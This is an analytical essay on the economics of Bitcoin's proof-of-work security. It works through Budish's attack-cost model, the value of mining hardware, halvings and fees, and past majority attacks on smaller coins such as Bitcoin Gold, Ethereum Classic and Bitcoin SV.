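Budish contrasts this with the way businesses usually come to trust each other, which is by dealing repeatedly. Suppose a wholesaler earns $1,000 a month from a customer and values a dollar next month at 99 cents today. The whole future relationship is then worth $1,000/(1 − 0.99) = $100,000. If the customer would leave for good after being cheated, the wholesaler gains from cheating only if it brings in more than $100,000. In symbols, with τ for the profit per period, δ for the present value of a dollar one period ahead and b for the gain from cheating, the wholesaler stays honest if

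**b ≤ τ/(1 − δ)**

Once the relationship exists, this protection costs nothing to maintain. The $100,000 is at stake every month, and neither side has to spend it.

In Budish's model, miners have no such stake. Free entry competes their profit down to zero, so τ is zero and they have no future profit to lose. Only the expense of outspending everyone else for a few hours deters an attacker, so honest miners have to keep spending at that level all the time. Budish compares this to a brand that is only as trusted as its latest advertising budget, or a country that is only as secure as its current spending on border guards. A police force can protect many banks at once, as long as robbers do not hit them all together, but Bitcoin needs the equivalent of a full force at every bank.

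The contrast is slightly overstated. Zero profit describes the last miner who finds it worth taking part. A miner with unusually cheap electricity earns more than its costs and so has future profits to protect, though it loses them only if the attack hurts the price. Budish also doubts that repeated dealing would be enough on its own for large financial transactions, which rely on courts and collateral as well.

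### Is there anything worth stealing?

Many people who read the 2018 version replied that nobody could double spend a billion dollars' worth of bitcoin. Budish answers that his argument is conditional. If banks and large companies came to use Bitcoin for everyday payments, an attacker could make payments of that size without attracting notice, and the cost of deterring attacks would become absurdly high.

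This is a fair answer about a billion dollars, but the objection has a bigger problem with small thefts. On flow costs alone, the present reward deters a base-case theft of only $2.8 million, even before subtracting the attacker's own rewards. In May 2018 attackers reportedly stole $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold, a much smaller coin. If the flow cost were the only obstacle, Bitcoin would already be worth attacking, so something else must be protecting it. One obvious possibility is that nobody can rent enough machines. An outside attacker in the base case would need more than five million Antminer S21 XPs for an afternoon, and no rental market offers close to that many.

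In *LASB* (short for "liquidity-adjusted security budget"), Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026) make the most detailed case that large gains are hard to collect. They estimate that under market conditions on 8 January 2026, an attack would have cost $24.1 billion, and the attacker could have taken out about $1.02 billion. Their analysis is mainly about bets on a price fall, a separate subject, and leaves out attackers who do not need a profit. But most of the $24.1 billion is the price of the machines, and the comparison treats all of it as lost. If the attacker could rent the machines or resell them, the cost would drop to a few million dollars, far less than the $1.02 billion gain, so the difficulty of cashing out protects Bitcoin only if the attacker also loses the machines.

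### Would longer waits help?

Exchanges can make attacks less profitable by asking for more confirmations. If spending and waiting take a week instead of two hours, the reward needed per block falls from 5% of V to 0.09%, as the table shows. Deterring a $1 billion theft would still cost $47.8 billion a year, more than six times what miners earn now.

The figures in the table cover the whole attack, however many people the attacker robs. A two-hour wait is too short if an attacker has deposited $2 million at each of ten exchanges, because the attack would cost $2.8 million and the deposits total $20 million. Each exchange might still consider the wait long enough, because it sees only its own $2 million deposit and has no reliable way to tell which deposits at other exchanges belong to the same person.

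Exchanges could also watch for missing hash rate. In the inside attack described above, public blocks would arrive every 24 minutes instead of every ten, and a careful exchange could stop withdrawals. Exchanges would see no such sign if an outside attacker used new machines, or if an inside attacker used the method in Leshno, Pass and Shi's proof and waited for the money before starting. That inside attacker would have to erase 12 blocks that the public chain already had, which would take a 59% miner about 12 hours, but with no frictions the attack would still cost nothing.

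A longer wait raises the attacker's upfront spending, but the attacker loses money only through frictions and price falls. With κ = 0.1 and no price fall, X is 10% of the gross cost, or $280,000 after two hours and about $15 million after a week.

Budish takes more seriously a system in which large, infrequent payments go on the blockchain with long waits, while small payments happen elsewhere and only their balances are settled on the chain. The small payments then depend on some other source of trust, and he asks what the blockchain adds.

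### Does the value at risk grow with use?

The economists Chiu and Koeppl are more optimistic. In their 2022 model, an attacker double spends a single payment of fixed size. As Bitcoin becomes more valuable, the block reward grows and the payment doesn't, so the system becomes safer. Budish objects that an attacker would look for the largest payments available.

Budish's reply is stronger than the joke suggests. If twice as many shops and exchanges accept bitcoin, an attacker can cheat twice as many in the same attack, even if each payment is no larger than before. Chiu and Koeppl's assumption would hold only if new users did not increase the total amount that someone could buy with bitcoin and take away within a few hours.

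To see what growth in V would cost, Budish supposes that an attacker can double spend an amount equal to everything honest users pay over k blocks. If k is six blocks and the victims wait another six, miners have to earn 30% of the value of all payments to deter an attack. With a one-day wait, the figure falls to 3.3%, roughly what card payments cost. If the attacker can instead double spend a full day's payments while victims wait only an hour, the figure rises to nearly 80%. These figures assume average payment volume, but real attackers could gain more by striking at a busy time. In 2023, Bitcoin's busiest hour had 7.5 times the payment volume of an average hour.

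Fitting a thousand times as many payments into each block would cut the cost of deterring a $1 billion theft from $25,000 to $25 per payment. But Budish notes that V would probably grow too.

### Could Bitcoin's rules make attacks more expensive?

The economist Andolfatto (2019), discussing *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* at an Atlanta Fed conference, asked whether the block reward could depend on the largest payment, so that users would pay for heavy protection only when they needed it. Budish calculates that protecting one $1 billion payment in the base case would cost $50 million per block for the 14 blocks an attack lasts, or $700 million. With a week's wait, the reward per block would be much smaller, but miners would have to receive it for 1,023 blocks, for a total of about $930 million. An attacker could also avoid triggering the higher reward by splitting one large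 payment into many small ones.

Andolfatto also asked whether Bitcoin could grow by splitting into several coins. Each coin would have less to steal but also a smaller reward to pay for its defence, so the ratio between the two would not improve. If the coins used the same machines, security could get worse, because a miner with a modest share of the machines could point them all at one coin and have a majority there.

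Another reply is that victims can retaliate. Moroz and three co-authors, whose 2020 paper Budish summarises, consider a victim who also rents a majority of the mining power and extends the original chain until it is the longest again, which restores the payment. If attacking costs almost nothing, so does retaliating, and an attacker who expects retaliation has little reason to start. Budish accepts the logic but points out that it requires every large user of Bitcoin to be able and willing to assemble a majority at a moment's notice.

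Leshno, Pass and Shi trace the weakness to the longest-chain rule. To deter attacks, the rules would have to leave attackers worse off than honest miners, but nothing in a block shows which kind of miner found it. If a network failure cut North America off from South America for a day, miners on each side would honestly extend their own chain, and when the connection returned, the longest-chain rule would drop the shorter one. A majority attacker in effect pretends to have been cut off, then presents a longer chain.

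Budish explains that destroying any coins whose owner has signed two conflicting payments would be a dangerous fix. A buyer could receive the goods, then sign a second payment and wipe out the seller's money.

Leshno, Pass and Shi propose a different rule called Stubborn Nakamoto. Each computer waits to treat a payment as final until it has had time to learn whether any other computer has seen a conflicting record. After that it never reverses the payment, however long a rival chain grows. The researchers prove that this prevents double spending even by an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as messages between honest computers arrive within a known time. The proof shows that this kind of security requires no spending on mining. However, when the computers cannot safely add payments, the system stops and people have to restart it from outside. The system therefore depends on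 whoever restarts it, and Budish asks what an open network contributes if it needs such help.

Other designers want to replace guessing with work that has value of its own, such as running AI models for paying customers. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) finds that this does not make attacks cheaper once prices have adjusted. The cost of an attack stays proportional to the block reward, as in Bitcoin, even though an attacker could sell the output during the attack and the machines would presumably keep much of their value if the coin collapsed. But this calculation assumes that the attacker's rewards become worthless, so it corresponds to the gross cost in Budish's second equation. If the coin kept its price, the rewards would offset that cost here too.

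Ideally, a protocol would penalize an attacker without harming honest participants. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when this is possible. It can work in systems like Ethereum, where participants lock up coins instead of running machines, because the software can destroy the coins of anyone who signs two conflicting records. This requires a reliable network and an attacker with less than two thirds of the locked coins. The paper proves that such a penalty is impossible for a broad class of systems that includes Bitcoin. Bitcoin's software has no control over an attacker's machines, so they can lose their value only through a fall in bitcoin's price or through something people do outside the protocol.

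## How much does an attacker lose on specialised machines?

The attacker in the previous section pays almost nothing, because they return the machines afterwards or sell them at the old price. That is hard to do with ASICs, which have no use besides mining. If an attack ruins bitcoin, the attacker loses the value of the machines (the stock cost), which is thousands of times larger than the cost of running them for an afternoon.

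An attacker can't avoid this by using ordinary computers. Budish estimates that someone who controlled all of Amazon Web Services, with about $65 billion of equipment, would have about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash rate. An outside attacker can't rent enough ASICs either. Wang and colleagues found 2 to 3 petahashes per second for rent, while the whole network runs at about a million. An outside attacker therefore has to buy machines, and an inside attacker has to use machines that are already mining.

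This protection has a drawback. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, sums up Budish's working paper as a "pick-your-poison conundrum" in which Bitcoin is either very expensive for what it does or vulnerable to collapse.

### What are all the machines worth?

Budish splits c, the cost of running one unit of computing power for one block, into two parts. Let C be the price of the machine and r the fraction of that price that the owner must earn back per block, to cover interest, risk and the machine's loss of value with age. Let η be the other costs, mainly electricity. Then c = rC + η, and the rule that miners spend as much as they earn becomes

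**N·(rC + η) = P**

The capital share μ is rC/(rC + η), so miners as a group spend μP per block on machines. That makes N·rC = μP, and dividing by r gives the value of all the machines:

**N·C = μP/r**

An outside attacker has to bring at least this much. If the attack makes the machines worthless, the network is safe as long as

**N·C > V, which means P > (r/μ)·V**

The flow cost is so small by comparison that Budish leaves it out.

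He assumes that μ is 0.4 and that machines must earn 50% of their price a year, because they age quickly and mining is risky. He puts the rate per block at 0.0008%. This matches compound growth, since a sum that grows by 0.00077% in each of the year's 52,560 blocks ends the year 50% larger. Dividing 50% by 52,560 would give 0.00095%.

With these figures, r/μ is 0.002%, so the reward per block has to be at least 0.002% of V, instead of the 5% required when counting the flow cost alone. The same reward therefore deters a theft 2,500 times as large. Over a year, miners have to earn about as much as the largest possible theft, so deterring a $100 billion theft would cost a little over $100 billion a year instead of two and a half times the world's economic output. In the example where miners had to earn 30% of the value of all payments, they now need only 0.012%, which is less than most payment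 fees.

Miners were earning $250,000 per block when Budish wrote, which by the formula makes all the machines together worth $12.5 billion. He checked this against shop prices. Matching the network in August 2023 would have taken about 2.3 million Antminer S19j XPs at $4,983 each, or $11.5 billion.

The reward is now about $140,000, which lowers the total to $7 billion. The total ranges from $5.9 billion to $7.3 billion depending on how the yearly rate is converted. The gain of 2,500 times stays the same because it doesn't depend on P.

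Other methods give quite different totals:

| Method | All machines | Half of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budish's formula at $250,000 per block | $12.5bn | $6.3bn |
| The same formula at $140,000 per block | $7bn | $3.5bn |
| *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*: 1,000 EH/s at $20 per terahash per second | $20bn | $10bn |
| Present profit of an Antminer S21 XP, applied to 1,000 EH/s | $2.5bn | $1.2bn |

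The $20 billion figure dates from June and uses one price for every machine, old or new. The $2.5 billion figure comes from discounting, at Budish's rate, the 77 cents a day that an S21 XP earns after electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. It is probably too low because it assumes that the present slump will last forever. Buyers will pay something for the chance that bitcoin's price recovers, and the machines that keep running will earn more as others switch off.

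The last column shows roughly what an inside attacker has at stake, which is half of what an outsider risks. The other half of the fleet loses just as much value, but that loss falls on other people. At the lowest estimate, the inside attacker's machines are worth little more than the $1.02 billion that Wang and colleagues thought an attacker could cash out in January.

An outsider also has to find the machines. Wang and colleagues estimate that a majority takes 1.4 million new ones, but those would supply only 51% of the existing hash rate, which is about a third of the total once they are added. To reach half, an outsider has to match the whole existing network. That takes about 3.8 million S21 XPs, or some 15 months of world production at the three million a year that Wang and colleagues assume. Buying that many would raise the price, and they note that machines became three to five times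 as expensive in the boom of 2017–2018. An outsider who paid such a markup would lose it on resale even if bitcoin's price never moved.

According to *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a manufacturer or a state could stockpile idle ASICs without anyone noticing. But a manufacturer that used them in an attack would destroy its own market. The largest manufacturer, Bitmain, reported in 2018 that 95% of its revenue came from selling mining hardware (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021, *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*).

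### How does a price fall reach the machines?

So far the machines have lost all their value. The deterrence inequality uses a smaller loss, Δ/μ, when the price falls only part of the way. To derive it, suppose that the price falls permanently by Δ and that the same machines keep running. Miners now earn (1 − Δ)P per block. Their other costs are still (1 − μ)P, so (μ − Δ)P is left for the owners of the machines, who used to get μP. The machines' value falls in the same proportion:

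**new value / old value = (μ − Δ)/μ = 1 − Δ/μ**

Suppose a machine earns $100, of which $60 pays for electricity and $40 goes to the owner. If Bitcoin's price falls 10%, the machine earns $90, the electricity still costs $60, and the owner gets $30, so the machine has lost a quarter of its value. If the price falls 40%, the owner gets nothing.

The attacker can't lose more than the full value of the machines, which is why the inequality has min(1, Δ/μ). Budish's July 2024 draft has "max" instead, but one of its footnotes says the machines are worth zero once Δ exceeds μ, which requires "min".

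Multiplying the share lost, Δ/μ, by the machines' total value, μP/r, makes μ cancel out. For any fall smaller than μ, the whole fleet loses

**ΔP/r**

At the present reward, a lasting 30% fall in bitcoin's price would cost all miners together about $5.3 billion, and an attacker with half the machines about $2.6 billion. The capital share determines only the maximum loss. If the fall lasted one month, the whole network would lose about $180 million, which is 30% of one month's income.

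This matters for proposals to make mining depend more on hardware. Dubrovsky, Ball and Penkovsky (2019), in *Optical Proof of Work*, suggest replacing Bitcoin's hash function with one suited to chips that compute with light and use little energy. They mainly want to save electricity and let people mine where electricity is expensive. If μ rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the most that miners could lose would double, but they would lose the same as now from a 30% fall.

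The formula also assumes that all machines are equally efficient. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a petahash per second costs $16.20 a day in electricity on the S21 XP and $27.60 on the older S19K Pro. Suppose that each model supplies half of the hash rate and that a petahash per second earns $36.50 a day. Electricity then takes 60% of income, so μ is 0.4, and under the formula a 40% price fall makes every machine worthless.

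In practice, the older machines would start losing money and some owners would switch them off. The difficulty would fall, and the remaining machines would earn more until a petahash per second earned $27.60 and the older machines broke even. The S21 XP would have $11.40 left after electricity instead of $20.30, a loss of 44%. All the machines together would lose 61% of their value. An attacker with the most efficient machines loses less than the formula suggests because rivals switch off their machines first. *PDoS* (2026), which studies a denial-of-service attack on blockchains like Bitcoin's, likewise finds that the most vulnerable hash power goes offline first.

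Budish mentions another simplification. Bitcoin's price fluctuates, so even a machine that earns nothing today has some value to a buyer who thinks the price may rise.

### Why does it matter that the money is already spent?

The price an owner paid for a machine is irrelevant to the decision to attack. Someone who paid $5,000 for a machine now worth $700 has only $700 to lose.

The spending does affect how many honest machines an attacker has to beat, as *Why fixed costs matter for proof-of-work based cryptocurrencies* (Garratt and van Oordt, 2020) explains. If people mined with rented general-purpose computers, they would stop as soon as income fell below the full cost, and a 30% fall in price would drive away 30% of the hash rate. The owner of an ASIC can't get the purchase price back by stopping, so they have reason to continue as long as income covers electricity. If fixed costs are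 40% of the full cost (μ = 0.4), nobody has a reason to stop until the price has fallen by more than 40%.

The 2023 journal version finds that the hash rate of coins like Bitcoin responds less to a price shock than that of other coins, and that this weaker response is important in preventing double-spending attacks. Without it, a price fall could start a spiral in which machines leave the network, an attack gets cheaper and the price falls again. Recent data fit the theory, as bitcoin's price fell by about a quarter between late November and early December while the hash rate fell by only about 7%. Some miners may still be waiting to see whether the price recovers, so the hash rate could fall further.

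An attacker who pays full price for new machines loses money after such a fall, because the rewards no longer cover that price. But the loss is small in a short attack. After a 30% fall, the loss in the base-case attack would equal six of the old block rewards, or less than $1 million. An attacker who bought used machines at their new, lower value would avoid this loss.

### When is there less to lose?

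Old machines may be worth almost nothing already. At the present reward, the S19K Pro covers its electricity only if the owner pays less than about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the S21 XP only below 5.9 cents. At five cents, electricity takes 85% of the S21 XP's income, so a further 15% fall in bitcoin's price would wipe out its profit if no other machines switched off. *PDoS* also adds 15% to the electricity bill for cooling, maintenance and administration, which would cut the S21 XP's profit from 77 cents a day to 11.

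Someone who attacked with old machines would lose hardly any capital, and not much on electricity over a few hours. Running a million petahashes per second on S19K Pros at five cents per kilowatt-hour would lose about $8.6 million a day after block rewards, or less than $1 million during a base-case attack. But the attacker would struggle to find enough old machines. The recent drop in hash rate suggests that miners have switched off machines that provided about 7% of the network's hash rate, far short of a majority. Idle machines could help an inside attacker who was already close to a majority.

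Machines also keep their value if they can mine another coin. Bitcoin's ASICs can mine Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017 and uses the same hash function. Let s be the attacked coin's share of the rewards that these machines can earn. If that coin's price falls by a fraction Δ, total rewards fall by sΔ and the machines lose sΔ/μ of their value. If the coin pays 1% of the rewards, even a complete collapse would reduce the machines' value by only 2.5%. That is why Garratt and van Oordt find that smaller coins can lose the protection that specialised machines provide, and why Capponi and colleagues warn that a small part of a large coin's hash rate is enough to attack a small coin. Bitcoin pays nearly all the rewards, so its s is close to one. After an attack on Bitcoin, the machines would keep their value only if its users moved to another coin with the same hash function and that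 coin's price rose.

Budish's calculation assumes that an attacker can't sell the machines before the price falls. An attack can stay secret for hours, but selling billions of dollars' worth of machines takes much longer. Wang and colleagues, who assume a total hash rate of 750 EH/s, think that far less than a majority of it could change hands quickly. The ten largest listed mining companies had about 370 EH/s at the end of 2025, nearly half of that total, but a listed company can't sell its machines without investors noticing.

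### Chips and sites

Besides ASICs, a mining company has buildings, transformers, a grid connection and often a long contract for cheap electricity. Capponi and colleagues build their model around such contracts, which usually cap how much power the miner can use. Because these caps keep the lowest-cost miners from expanding without limit, less efficient miners stay in business, and the lowest-cost ones earn a profit on every block. If the sites could only be used for mining, that profit would add to what an attacker could lose.

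But AI data centres need the same things, and mining companies have started to sell to them. In November 2025, IREN, which began as a bitcoin miner, announced a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion to provide Microsoft with AI computing. Cipher Mining announced a 15-year lease with Amazon Web Services for 300 megawatts, worth about $5.5 billion. Bitfarms said it would wind down its bitcoin mining by 2027 and convert its sites. These are contracts and plans, and a company can keep mining until the new buildings are ready.

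Miners have strong financial reasons to move to AI. Cipher's lease with Amazon is worth about $367 million a year, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour if Amazon used the full 300 megawatts around the clock. The S21 XP now earns less than one cent per kilowatt-hour after electricity costs. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because a data centre costs far more to build than a shed of ASICs, but the gap is wide.

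This reduces the deterrent in three ways:

- The site keeps its value if bitcoin collapses. In the formula, the cost of a site then belongs with electricity, because both have other uses. If sites make up a quarter of what Budish counts as capital, μ for the chips alone is 0.3 instead of 0.4. The value at stake falls from $7 billion to about $5.3 billion, and a 30% price fall is enough to destroy all of it.
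- AI companies bid up the value of power. An S21 XP can't pay more than 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at the moment. Where someone else will pay more than that for the electricity and the site, even one of the better ASICs is worth nothing beyond what another miner would give for it.
- Companies that leave mining sell or switch off their ASICs. The honest hash rate falls, and there are more cheap machines for an attacker to buy.

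However, a company with a 15-year lease to protect has a lot to lose from a criminal conviction. This loss counts as punishment, L, and depends on somebody identifying the attacker.

### Would machines with other uses make attacks cheaper?

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* explains why doing paid work, such as running AI models, doesn't lower the flow cost of an attack.

Suppose the block reward is $140,000 and an hour of computing costs $1. If the work has no other use, miners buy 140,000 hours per block, and an attacker who buys half as much pays $70,000. Suppose instead that each hour also earns 60 cents from AI customers. Mining then costs only 40 cents an hour, so more miners join until they are buying 350,000 hours per block. Half of that is 175,000 hours, which again costs $70,000. The customers pay part of the attacker's costs, but they pay the same share of every other miner's,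 so the attacker has more computing power to match.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Anyone can start mining, and competition has already driven profits to zero.
- The attacker can sell useful work at the market price, like other miners.
- Block rewards earned during the attack are worthless. If the attacker can cash in a fraction of them, the cost falls by that fraction.
- The calculation covers a single block and leaves out the value of machines and coins.

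The author, Rafael Pass, wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs. A blockchain of this kind, the Pearl Network, has already launched.

Pass accepts that the last assumption matters, because AI chips would still be useful after a coin collapsed and ASICs would not. He argues that AI chips could lose value anyway if block rewards had been subsidising AI work, since demand for the chips would shrink when the subsidy ended. With plausible figures (mining adds 30% to the computing needed, the subsidy lowers the price of AI work by 13%, and a 1% lower price raises demand by about 2%), his formula gives a loss of 42%. The market for AI chips is much larger than the market for ASICs, so the total loss in money could be larger.

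But where the coin is small compared with the AI market, many AI chips are not used for mining, and their owners could use them to attack the network without buying anything. Those chips would keep their full value if the coin collapsed. For such coins, useful work removes most of the stock cost of an attack.

Pass also points out that machines may not be a miner's largest asset. He puts the coins attributed to miners at about $50 billion, two to three times the value of the ASICs. This would make ΔQ the larger term, but only if the people who hold the coins also control the machines. Coins mined years ago may belong to people who no longer mine.

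### What happens as the subsidy shrinks?

The value of the machines rises and falls with the block reward, nearly all of which is subsidy. The subsidy is next due to halve in 2028. The table applies Budish's formula to each halving, leaving out fees.

| From about | Subsidy per block (bitcoin) | Value of all machines at $44,600 per bitcoin | Bitcoin price that keeps the value at $7bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
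| now | 3.125 | $7.0bn | $44,600 |
| 2028 | 1.5625 | $3.5bn | $89,200 |
| 2032 | 0.78 | $1.7bn | $178,400 |
| 2036 | 0.39 | $0.9bn | $356,800 |
| 2040 | 0.20 | $0.4bn | $713,600 |

A higher bitcoin price offsets the effect of halvings on the machines' dollar value, but it also makes a double spend worth more. The machines are worth about 157,000 bitcoin today and will be worth about half that after the 2028 halving, regardless of the price.

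A halving affects a machine's revenue much like a 50% fall in the bitcoin price, except that everybody knows the approximate date. Nobody will pay much in early 2028 for an inefficient machine that will stop being profitable a few months later. The amount an attacker could lose on such machines therefore starts to shrink before the halving.

In Capponi and colleagues' calibrated model, the cost of an attack depends heavily on the mining reward but little on hardware efficiency. More efficient hardware lets miners afford more hash rate, so an attacker needs more too, but each unit of hash rate costs less.

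Fees would have to replace the subsidy, but at present they bring in about $850 per block, or roughly 43 cents per payment if a block holds 2,000 payments. To match today's reward, they would have to reach about $70 per payment. Users have little reason to offer that much, because a fee gets the payer's own transaction into a block sooner, while the security it helps fund is shared by everyone who holds bitcoin. Users rely on other people's fees, so together they pay too little. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) reviews work on this problem, which some call the "tragedy of the common chain".

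Relying on fees could also change how small miners behave. Fees build up while miners look for a block, whereas the subsidy is the same every time. Suppose a miner has just taken $10,000 of fees and left almost nothing in the queue. Another miner can try to replace that block with one that takes only $5,000 and leaves the rest, so that the next miner earns more by building on the replacement. Carlsten et al. (2016) call this undercutting, and a miner can do it without a majority of the network's computing power.

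Gong and three co-authors replied in 2022 that the original model exaggerates the gain from undercutting because it lets each block include every waiting payment, while real blocks have limited space. When more payments are waiting than fit into a block, the next block is worth mining anyway, so the fees that an undercutter leaves behind are less tempting. Their paper also shows that miners can protect themselves by choosing which payments to include. This defence works best when there is a queue, and the current low fees suggest that there often isn't one.

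Garratt and van Oordt are more hopeful about double spending, concluding that things look "less gloomy" for Bitcoin once one takes specialised hardware into account. The Bank of Canada's summary of their work presents this as an answer to experts who expect Bitcoin to become vulnerable as rewards decline. Their argument explains why ASICs protect Bitcoin better than ordinary computers would at the same reward, but the protection still shrinks as the reward falls. With no subsidy and fees at their present level, all the machines together would be worth about $43 million under Budish's formula, and an inside attacker would be risking about half of that.

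## What happened to the price of coins that were attacked?

Nobody has been able to measure Δ, the lasting fall in price after an attack, for Bitcoin, so the evidence comes from smaller coins, where attackers have succeeded many times.

Budish lists eight attacks between 2018 and 2021 on coins that split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum, with the amounts the press reported stolen. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) covers five of them. It compares each coin's price five days after the attack with what the price would have been had it moved in step with bitcoin, and expresses the difference as a dollar loss on the attacker's block rewards. Dividing that loss by the rewards gives the approximate percentages in the last column.

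| Attack | Deepest reorganisation | Reported theft | Coin's market value the day before | Price after five days, relative to bitcoin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin Gold, 16 May 2018 | 22 blocks (3.7 hours) | $18.6m | $1.0bn | −12% |
| Ethereum Classic, 5 January 2019 | 140 blocks (31 minutes) | $1.1m | $560m | −21% |
| Bitcoin Gold, 23 January 2020 | 16 blocks (2.7 hours) | $72,000 | $190m | +19% |
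| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks (13 hours) | $5.6m | $860m | −14% |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks (15 hours) | $1.7m | $840m | −6% |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks (25 hours) | unknown | $760m | no estimate |
| Bitcoin SV, 24 June 2021 | unknown | unknown | $2.4bn | no estimate |
| Bitcoin SV, 3 August 2021 | unknown | unknown | $2.7bn | no estimate |

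Some of these attackers may have had slightly less than half of the hash rate. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* calculates that 44% to 49% would have given an even chance of success in the five attacks it covers. Budish writes that the crypto press suspected sabotage was part of the motive in all eight attacks but gave few details.

### Bitcoin Gold

Bitcoin Gold split from Bitcoin in October 2017 so that people could mine with ordinary graphics cards, which are also easy to rent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto Spat Sees BTG Delisted from Exchange After Attack*, the 2018 attacker reportedly rented computing power on NiceHash, an online marketplace. The victims of the attack were exchanges.

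The $18.6 million figure is probably an upper limit. CoinGeek reports that the attacker's address received more than 388,200 coins between 16 and 18 May, but that it was unclear whether all of them came from double spending. The Bitcoin Gold developers wrote that they could count the attempts but could not tell how many had succeeded, or be certain which exchanges the attacker had targeted. Even so, the sum was large for the coin. Budish estimates that it equaled about 74% of an average day's payments.

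Fortune (2018) reported on 29 May that Bitcoin Gold's price had fallen slightly after the double-spend attack, with no sign of panic selling. Paganini (2018), in *Bitcoin Gold hit by double-spend attack, exchanges lose over $18 million*, put the coin's market value at $827 million on 24 May, 17% less than on the day before the attack. Part of that drop reflected a falling market, since the coin fell about 12% against bitcoin over five days.

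The exchange Bittrex later asked the project for more than 12,000 coins in compensation, worth about $255,000 according to The Next Web (2018). The developers refused, and Bittrex announced that it would stop trading the coin in September. By then the price had fallen to about $21, from $48 at the time of the attack. Small coins in general fell steeply that year, so it is hard to say how much of this decline the attack caused.

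The second attack, in January 2020, was much smaller. Shome (2020), in *Bitcoin Gold Suffers 51% Attack, $72,000 in BTG Double Spend*, describes an analysis by James Lovejoy of MIT, who found two deep reorganisations that double spent 7,167 coins. The same address had mined both rival branches. Over the next five days Bitcoin Gold gained about 19% on bitcoin. (Lovejoy, in *Reorgs on Bitcoin Gold*, also describes counterattacks on this coin.)

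### Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic kept Ethereum's original record when the Ethereum community split in 2016. At the time of these attacks, it used the same hash function as Ethereum, a far larger coin, so a small fraction of Ethereum's miners could have overpowered it.

The US exchange Coinbase noticed the first attack on 5 January 2019 and stopped moving customers' coins. Coinbase reported eight further reorganisations containing double spends, for a total of 88,500 coins, in an announcement quoted in ESJ's *Coinbase, Bitfly Say Reorganizations Detected on Ethereum Classic's Blockchain* (2019). The total later rose to 219,500 coins, or $1.1 million, according to FinTech Futures' *Ethereum Classic trading frozen due to double spend drama*. TokenPost reported that Bitfly, which runs a website for inspecting blockchains, had confirmed several reorganisations of more than 100 blocks.

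Ethereum Classic's developers at first denied that an attack had happened. According to ForkLog, they wrote in a message they later deleted that the chip maker Linzhi had confirmed testing new mining machines and that nobody had detected any double spends. Coinbase did count double spends, but its count does not show where the hash rate came from.

Reports of the price reaction also conflict. The Hacker News' *Ethereum Classic (ETC) Hit by Double-Spend Attack Worth $1.1 Million* (2019) reports that the price fell immediately, while crypto.news' *Coinbase Suspends Ethereum Classic Transactions after Double Spend Attack* quotes a commentator who thought it had "barely budged". *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) gives a high of about $5.51 and a low of about $4.93, a drop of roughly 10%, which could reasonably be described either way for a coin this volatile.

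Ethereum Classic suffered three attacks in August 2020, with much deeper reorganisations. Second-hand accounts sometimes get the details wrong. For example, *FlexiChain 2.0* (2023) describes the first attack as 4,280 blocks mined over four days, although the network normally produces that many in about 16 hours.

Budish puts the coin's market value at $860 million on 31 July, $840 million on 5 August, after the first attack, and $760 million on 28 August, after the second. These figures imply that the price fell by roughly 2% in the first few days and 12% over four weeks. The table's estimate for the first attack is −14% over almost the same days as the 2% fall, so the result depends heavily on the exact starting point and on the comparison with bitcoin.

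The attacks did no visible long-term harm to the price. Ethereum Classic's market value peaked at $15.6 billion in the 2021 boom, about 18 times its value before the first August attack. After one of the attacks, a columnist in GlobalCapital's *Byte Me* wrote that holders "didn't seem to mind", although a 51% attack "should be lethal" to a cryptocurrency.

### Bitcoin SV

Bitcoin SV is the only coin in the table that Bitcoin's own ASICs can mine, but it is a poor guide to Bitcoin because the owners of those machines had almost nothing to lose. Its miners received as many new coins per block as Bitcoin's, at a price of about $144 in August 2021, so Bitcoin SV made up far less than 1% of what the machines could earn. By the formula for machines that can mine several coins, even a complete collapse of Bitcoin SV would have cost their owners less than 2.5% of the machines' value.

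Bitcoin SV's price did not collapse after the attacks in June, July and August. The coin's market value was about 12% higher on the day before the August attack than on the day before the June attack. Adam James, an editor at the exchange OKEx's research arm, called the effect on the price almost negligible in August, though he expected faith in the coin to suffer. Nobody has reliably reported how much the attackers took or how deep the reorganisations were, so these attacks are weak evidence for anything beyond the price.

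### Did Qubic ever control Monero?

The largest recent case involved no known theft. Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom, and people mine it with ordinary computer processors. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, set them to mining Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Qubic said it sold the Monero it earned to buy back and destroy its own tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. Ved argues in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that mining on ordinary processors had opened Monero to more people but left its total hash rate low enough for Qubic's incentives to matter.

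On 12 August, Qubic caused a six-block reorganisation of Monero's blockchain. Coinspeaker put Qubic's share of the hash rate at about 36%. The Defiant reported that BitMEX Research, the research arm of a derivatives exchange, found no evidence of a double spend and doubted that Qubic had a majority. Riccardo Spagni, a former lead developer of Monero, argued that a miner with a real majority would have kept going, taken all the rewards and driven the other miners out.

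Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, later measured Qubic's share of Monero's blocks. Because Monero conceals who receives each block reward, they combined records from Monero's network with data from Monero users who had been monitoring Qubic. They checked the result against keys that Qubic published after each week, which reveal its rewards. Qubic found 13,782 of 58,944 blocks, or 23.4%, over about 11 weeks. Its share rose above 50% in a few hours, but never over a whole day or week.

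Those few hours do not show a majority of the hash rate either, because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with a steady 35% of the hash rate would, by luck, find more than half of the blocks in about 3% of hours.

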